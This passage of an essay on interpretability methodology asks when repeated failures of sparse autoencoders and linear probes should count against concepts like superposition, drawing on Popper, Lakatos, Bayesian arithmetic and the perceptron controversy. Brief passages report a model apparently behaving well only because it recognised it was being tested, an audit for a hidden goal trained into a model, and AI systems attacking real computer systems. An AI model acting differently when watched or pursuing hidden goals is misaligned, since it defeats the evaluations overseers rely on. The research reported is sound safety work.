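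SimPO also normally starts from a competent model, which may matter. If training is short or moves in small steps, the policy may stay near that model without any penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model trained without a reference has more freedom to collapse or drift, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. To test this explanation, researchers could measure how far successful SimPO policies move from their starting points. If they stay as close as DPO policies do, closeness may still be important. Removing only the reference from DPO would give a cleaner comparison, since SimPO also adds length averaging and a margin.

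### When a success does support the concept

Success is still strong evidence for a concept when rival explanations made that success very unlikely. For example, the probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) tracked the state of simple symbolic tasks, such as whether the count of some symbol so far was odd or even. They were right at least 99.97% of the time on that task, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Memorization by the probe can't plausibly account for that difference.

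The support goes only to the claim that the baseline tested, however.

| What the method outperforms | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe with random or shuffled labels | The activations contain the information | Whether training put it there |
| The same method on a network with random weights | Training added something | Whether the model uses it |
| An equally well-tuned edit somewhere else | The location matters | Whether the model normally uses that location in the same way |
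| The same method without its supposed cause | The cause contributes to the success | Whether the cause works for the stated reason |

The baseline should get as much tuning as the method and remove the supposed cause while changing little else. Replacing the trained model with a random network, for example, removes everything the model learned but keeps much of the structure of the text.

An untested rival explanation can greatly weaken a result as evidence for a concept. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of success if the concept is true and a 5% chance on the null baseline, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 18. But suppose also that, if the concept is false, there is a 30% chance that another mechanism is at work, which would also produce success 90% of the time. The chance of success if the concept is false is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 31%, and the likelihood ratio is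 only about 3.

When researchers can name a rival explanation for a method's success, they can design a baseline for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. The researchers therefore built controls by shuffling the labels only among activations at the same position, so that the controls could also use position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

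## When repeated failure should count against a concept

Most of the failures described so far probably had a cause other than the concept. The SAEs were trained on the wrong texts, the Othello probes had the wrong labels, and the preference data left out some of the answers. Researchers had evidence for each diagnosis, but a sceptic could fairly point out that the concept was not at fault in any of them. If people can always find a faulty assumption to blame, no failure will count against the concept.

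In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (German 1934, English 1959), Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He also saw that logic can't force anyone to accept a refutation, because a defender can always add a hypothesis, adjust a definition or doubt the experimenter. So he proposed a rule that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system easier to refute.

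The discovery of Neptune shows how the rule works. Uranus had strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. This gave Newton's theory another way to fail, since astronomers could look there and find nothing. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier later blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. His proposal was equally respectable by Popper's standard, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the oddity became evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity.

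### Lakatos and the patience of chemists

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists rarely drop a theory over a failed prediction and are often right not to. In a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he proposed judging a whole series of theories instead of one at a time. Such a series, which he called a research programme, has a hard core that its supporters agree not to blame for failed predictions, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may change. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made, and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away results that are already known.

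One of Lakatos's examples is unusually close to the problem of failed methods. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, so chemists spent decades purifying them and still got about 35.5.

In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights of about 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one. The two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the chemists' methods of purification could not separate them. "The samples are impure" had sounded like a lame excuse for most of a century, and it was more or less right. (Prout wasn't entirely right, since the weights are only close to whole numbers.)

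Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. A programme that has degenerated for thirty years may still recover, so scientists can never tell from Lakatos's standard when to quit. Lakatos largely accepted this. He replied that a scientist may rationally stick with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit how badly it has done, but that journals should refuse to publish the resulting papers and foundations should refuse to pay for the work.

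### How much a second failure adds

Probability theory doesn't provide a deadline either, but it can show how fast confidence in a concept should fall. In the earlier example, the concept C started with a probability of 0.80 and the assumptions A with 0.50, and one failure lowered the probability of C to 0.68. Suppose a second method based on the same concept also fails.

If the second method depends on the same assumptions, both failures probably have the same cause. The chance of two failures is 0.10², or 0.01, if C and A are both true. It is 0.90², or 0.81, if C is true and A is false, and 0.95², or 0.90, if C is false. Weighting these by the starting probabilities gives

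probability of C = (0.40·0.01 + 0.40·0.81) / (0.40·0.01 + 0.40·0.81 + 0.20·0.90) ≈ 0.65

The second failure adds very little. But if the second method has its own assumptions, which independently have a 50% chance of being true, its failure multiplies the odds on C by 0.50/0.95, just as the first failure did. Together the two failures reduce the odds from 4 to 1 down to about 1.1 to 1, and the probability of C falls to 0.53. The table continues both calculations.

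| Number of failures | C, if every method shares the same assumptions | C, if each method has its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Ten failures that share their assumptions provide about as much evidence as two that don't. The middle column declines slowly, and only because the method fails slightly less often when A is false (90%) than when C is false (95%). If it failed equally often in both cases, no number of repetitions could bring the probability of C below 0.67. Prout's critics were in roughly this position, because each new measurement of chlorine relied on chemical purification.

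The right-hand column shows that blaming the assumptions is plausible after one failure but quickly becomes less so, provided that the methods really do differ. After five failures with separate assumptions, the sceptic can still say that the concept is fine and that all five assumptions were false. But the chance of that was only 1 in 32 to begin with, and C has dropped to 0.14.

Repeated failures often have more in common than they seem to. The DeepMind team's probes and AxBench's steering tests were quite different tasks, but both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a fault in how those SAEs were trained could have spoiled both. A useful second test changes the most doubtful link between the concept and the result, for example by using a dictionary trained in another way. Repeating a test also doesn't help if its result has no bearing on the concept. A disappointing SAE probe has a likelihood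 ratio of about 1 for superposition, so even ten such results would be little evidence against it.

### When good uses are hard to find

Smith and colleagues found their result on harmful requests disheartening, but it was not enough on its own to make them change direction. They gave more weight to the overall record of SAEs. Other groups had reported poor results in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few successes against clear baselines mostly came from niche or contrived settings, with simple concepts such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming). If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines".

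This is a better argument than counting failures, because it compares the record with what we would expect if the hopes were justified. Suppose that a major advance would beat strong baselines on half of a set of well-chosen tasks, and that a modest tool would do so on a tenth of them. The chance of exactly one win in six tasks is then 9% for the major advance and 35% for the modest tool, so the record favours the modest tool by almost four to one. Researchers had also looked hard for wins, and after years of work on SAEs they had every reason to publish any they found, so unreported successes are unlikely to explain the shortage.

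But the calculation treats the tasks as independent, and many of them used labelled datasets, which favour probes because a probe needs labelled examples. In December 2025 Nanda divided the tasks into two kinds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same team's work. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs lost to simple tools such as linear probes and steering vectors. When they didn't know what was going on inside the model and wanted hypotheses, SAEs were "actually pretty great". A long run of losses on labelled datasets is therefore much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

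Researchers at Anthropic have found uses of the other kind. *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying, see which SAE entries were active, and follow up on those for things like distress or the model's awareness of being tested. According to the same update, one difficulty is that a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of activations to look through, many of them about syntax.

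One response was to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train an SAE on the averages. A language model judge preferred its entries to an ordinary SAE's as descriptions of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a turn from ten random ones, at 74% against 95% for the ordinary SAE. Comparing two SAEs doesn't address the complaint about baselines, but it suggests that the tool had users who wanted to improve it.

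The scarcity of successes therefore supports the conclusion that the SAEs of early 2025 were not a broad advance over methods that need fewer resources for finding or changing things that researchers could already name. Smith and colleagues went further, saying that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform the field any time soon and that they "plausibly never will". The evidence for the long-term claim is thinner, as they partly acknowledged by writing that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, and neither conclusion bears on superposition itself.

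### From all features to some

The linear representation hypothesis is a better test of whether researchers protect their concepts too much. The strong version, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, and many people now hold only the weak version, that some features are. Popper would have been suspicious of this retreat because no single counterexample can refute the weak version, as Lee and colleagues point out.

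There is nothing wrong with giving up a false universal claim, but the replacement matters. Here the weak version is true but uninformative. It allows nearly everything the strong version ruled out, and it is false only of a network with no linear features at all. Researchers have already confirmed it for some networks. For example, adding the "mine" direction to the Othello model changed its moves as predicted.

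The linear representation hypothesis can still do damage if people use it to justify a stronger claim. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed cite the hypothesis as a reason for using a linear tool. But evidence that gender is linear in the last layer of one model gives little reason to expect deception to be linear in the middle of another.

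The narrower claims that Lee and colleagues prefer, about one feature in one layer of one model, are easy to refute once a researcher has decided how much error to allow in a linear readout. But each claim covers only its own feature, so a researcher who confirms 50 of them still has no claim about any other feature.

To get that content back, a researcher has to say in advance which features will be linear. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that comes close. It tested whether a linear map could turn a model's representation of a subject into its representation of a related object. This tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The claim that features become linear when they are common enough in training is narrower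 than the strong hypothesis, but it could be shown wrong, because anyone can count how often a new pair occurs and then check whether a linear map works for it. So far the link is only a correlation, and frequency may be a proxy for something else.

Engels and colleagues repaired the concept differently, by allowing a feature to occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. This also risks being too permissive, since a large enough subspace can hold anything. The idea gained some support when other teams found numbers stored as angles, though the weekday circle that made it famous now looks doubtful. In Lakatos's terms, retreating from "all features are single directions" to "some are" is degenerating by itself. It becomes progressive when someone adds a rule that predicts which features are single directions and the rule survives testing.

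### A direct challenge to superposition

Critics do not have to wait for enough methods to fail. They can challenge the evidence for the concept directly, as Cammarata did in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the observations that led people to believe in superposition. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread those observations.

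In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model, InceptionV1, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

Changing the networks produced more interesting evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of room, many neurons in the small ones should respond to strange mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network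 had several. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for language models. In a Qwen model, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison with random text made the task easier. The paper also accepts that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

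If these results hold up, they remove much of the support that superposition got from confusing neurons. That support was never very strong, since features at right angles can produce confusing neurons too. But clean neurons don't rule out superposition, and they might even require it in the shared activation vector that a language model's layers use to pass information to each other. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as that vector has dimensions, so if each neuron has its own function and writes its result along its own direction, many of those directions must overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make a similar point about features in general, which would have to pass through a space with too few dimensions even if we had a perfect list of them.

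Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, assume superposition rather than trying to prove it, but they use it to make predictions as well as to explain away trouble. If features have to share too few dimensions, some of the connections between them should be useless or harmful side effects of the crowding. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of words, and guessed without further evidence that crowding was the reason. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model small enough to score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. Lakatos would have approved of both projects, because the supporters of each predict something that the other side has no reason to expect.

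### Stopping use, funding or belief

A laboratory's decisions to stop using a method, stop funding research on it, or stop believing the concept behind it depend on different things, but outsiders tend to take any cutback in the method to mean that the concept has failed. Whether to believe the concept depends only on the evidence. Whether to use the method also depends on what else could do the job, and whether to fund research on it also depends on how much more work is likely to achieve, how soon, and what else the same people could be doing.

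Funding can change sharply while the evidence stays the same. Suppose a laboratory thinks a research agenda has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years and a 5% chance of succeeding within 18 months. If the laboratory then decides it needs results within 18 months, the agenda is worth an eighth as much to it, although nobody has learned anything new about neural networks.

DeepMind's announcement of March 2025 was mostly about funding. Smith and colleagues said they were deprioritizing fundamental research on SAEs for the moment but would keep using their existing SAEs as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and could imagine returning to them if someone made progress on the main problems. Their only comment on what to believe was that current SAEs were clearly far from finding a definitive set of the model's true concepts, and that they were unsure whether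 such a set exists. Their doubt about its existence concerns a stronger idea than superposition, which doesn't require such a set.

The team made a larger change that December. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it reported that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems whose solutions it could measure on current models. Its reasons were a mixture:

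- more capable models had made new questions possible to study
- progress on the ambitious goal had been disappointing
- most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and with models acting as agents
- the team put enough probability on very advanced AI within two to five years to value work that would pay off in that time

The team wrote that it couldn't rule out success for the ambitious approach, and that others need not stop working on it. It said SAEs had some use, but not enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them. It also listed superposition among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, which suggests it still thought superposition was real despite the SAE results.

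Google DeepMind's explanation of what went wrong is that for much of 2024 the team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely its SAEs reconstructed activations, which taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It now favours *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal, and starts with the simplest method that might work. Its favourite example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

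A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that judging research this way favors methods that beat a baseline over methods that produce understanding. The objection has some merit, because a field that kept only the methods that beat the baseline would have little idea why they did, and would be poorly prepared if they stopped working. But a proxy task can also test understanding. In one task the DeepMind team describes, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who had not been told the goal tried to find it.

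Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what models are thinking (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Most of the stated reasons concern the need for such work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude and other systems have also done things that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems.

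Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text is going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this newer approach. One language model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for an accurate copy. The method doesn't need features to be sparse or to be directions, so its success is weak evidence for or against superposition.

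The judgment that the agenda is "difficult" is credible because it comes from people who had spent years on it, and it lowers the odds that anyone will fully explain a large model soon. But it doesn't show that models lack features or that they don't store them in superposition. Turner and colleagues, at the same company, were still building on superposition in August.

### The perceptron

The best-known case of mistaking a verdict on a method for one on the concept behind it is older than any of these tools. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, a machine that learned to classify patterns. In its simplest form, fixed detectors each responded to some of the points on a grid. The machine added up their outputs using adjustable weights and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if any weights could do a task, his training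 rule would find some that did. The press, encouraged by the US Navy, reported that such machines would one day walk, talk and be conscious.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what these machines could not do. The smallest example is telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold θ. The machine must answer "no" when both inputs are off, so θ is at least 0. It must answer "yes" to either input alone, so w1 and w2 are each greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both are on. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed for the same reason, because a disc's colour depends on whether exactly one of two things is true.

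The book's theorems are about larger grids. Suppose a machine has to tell whether an odd number of points is on, and none of its detectors looks at more than k of the N points. Rearranging the points doesn't change the right answer, so if some weights work, averaging them over every rearrangement also works. The machine's total then depends only on how many points are on, and it is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. To be right every time, the total has to cross the threshold N times, once between 0 and 1, again between 1 and 2, and so on. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least N. On a 20 by 20 grid, some detector has to look at all 400 points. Minsky and Papert also proved that detectors with a fixed limit on how many points they see can't tell whether a figure on a large enough grid is connected.

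These theorems are about machines with one layer of trained weights. A second layer solves the small example. One unit detects "at least one input is on", another detects "both are on", and the output subtracts the second from the first. Researchers already knew that layered networks could compute such things, but they had no good way of training the earlier layers. Minsky and Papert did not prove that this was hopeless. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and said that finding out whether they were right was an important problem.

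The book's theorems became the accepted reason that neural networks fell out of favor, but there were other causes as well. In the popular story, the book proved that neural networks were a dead end, funding disappeared, and research stopped until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training all the layers. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, called this the "official history" in his 1996 paper, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. By his account, neural network researchers knew about the limits of a single layer before 1969. Several groups had already had trouble training more layers and were moving to other work, while symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules, was attracting more of the money and talent. Some researchers continued to work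 on neural networks throughout the 1970s.

Minsky and Papert similarly argued in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* that progress had nearly stopped before the book first appeared because the field lacked an adequate theory. They had an interest in saying so, but Olazaran's chronology partly supports their claim.

The theorems should hardly have lowered anyone's confidence in neural networks in general, because they identified the faulty assumption. In the worked example, someone who is certain that A is false lowers their probability for C only from 0.80 to 0.79 when the method fails. The years of failed attempts to train deeper networks were better evidence against neural networks, though many of those attempts shared the assumption that units should switch abruptly between on and off. An abrupt switch gives no gradient to follow, and backpropagation worked by replacing it with a smooth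 one.

Nobody in 1970 could train a deep network well, so a funder with a limited budget had a fair reason to support something else. That reason was based on the methods available at the time, and it would have been just as good if Minsky and Papert had never proved a theorem. We remember this case because neural networks came back, but plenty of abandoned ideas never did, so the comeback doesn't show that the funders of the 1970s were foolish.
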